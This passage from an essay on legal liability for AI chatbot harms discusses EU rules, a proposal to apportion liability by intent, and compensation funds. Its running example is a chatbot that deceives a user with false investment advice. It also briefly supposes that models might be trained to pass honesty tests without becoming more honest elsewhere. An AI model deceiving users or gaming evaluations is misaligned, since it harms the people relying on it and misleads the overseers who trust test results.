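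The directive does not impose liability for purely financial losses, so a user who followed false investment advice and lost her savings would need another legal basis for her claim. The EU had planned a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses renewed calls for such rules with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament. However, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers are divided.

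### Dividing by intent

Hilbert suggests dividing liability by how much each party's intent shaped the harmful output. People decide what the system should do at every stage of the pipeline, and he argues that the more specific their intentions were, the more responsibility they should bear. He regards a language model as a die with an enormous number of sides. Someone who makes a die that can land only one way knows the result, while someone who makes a fair die chooses the odds but not the number, and is responsible for foreseeable risks.

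One practical advantage of Hilbert's approach is that investigators can often find evidence of intent without retraining a model. They can read the deployer's instruction never to argue, the data supplier's promise of a medical check and any test results the fine-tuner ignored. The approach also allows joint liability when the contributions cannot be separated.

It is less clear how Hilbert's approach would produce shares. The deployer had the most specific intention, since it wanted a chatbot that did not contradict customers and got one. The data supplier wanted to save money and had no particular output in mind, so it would get a small share if specificity were the only standard. It should get a large share if we go by what each company could foresee. Hilbert uses both standards, along with causation, but gives no rule for combining them when they lead to different shares.

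The word "shaped" also brings back the original problem of estimating what each company's decisions changed, because a company may intend a result and have no effect on it. A court can adjust causal shares for intent, as the court in *Webb v Barclays Bank* did for fault, but it cannot use intent in place of those shares.

Hilbert looks to environmental law for a way to make companies produce the estimates. Under the US Superfund law on toxic waste, a polluter that wants to pay only its own share has to show what that share is. In the chatbot case, a similar rule would make the companies that hold the data and the models pay for retraining tests. A large developer could afford the tests more easily than a small data vendor, so a court might have to order the developer to share access.

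### Paying from a common fund

A compensation fund could pay the user without anyone dividing causation among the companies. Hilbert gives two American models, a vaccine fund that pays people with certain injuries from a tax on every dose, and an insurance pool shared by nuclear operators. About 60% of the vaccine fund's awards come from settlements in which the government makes no finding that a vaccine caused the injury. The EU directive allows such schemes alongside its own rules.

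A compensation fund would suit harms with millions of tiny contributors. AI companies could pay a small levy for each conversation, so small contributors, such as the woman who asked how to keep basil fresh, would not be billed. The deceived user would also be compensated sooner than if she sued the four companies.

The main drawback is that a flat levy costs a careful company as much as a careless one. The levy could instead rise with a chatbot's rate of false answers in independent tests, which are much cheaper than tracing each answer to its causes. Companies might then train their models to do well on those tests without making them more honest elsewhere. A levy on deployers would also do little to discourage the data supplier from skipping its next medical check. Hilbert intends such funds to complement liability for fault, so a fund could pay the user first, then sue the data supplier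 for breaking its promise.
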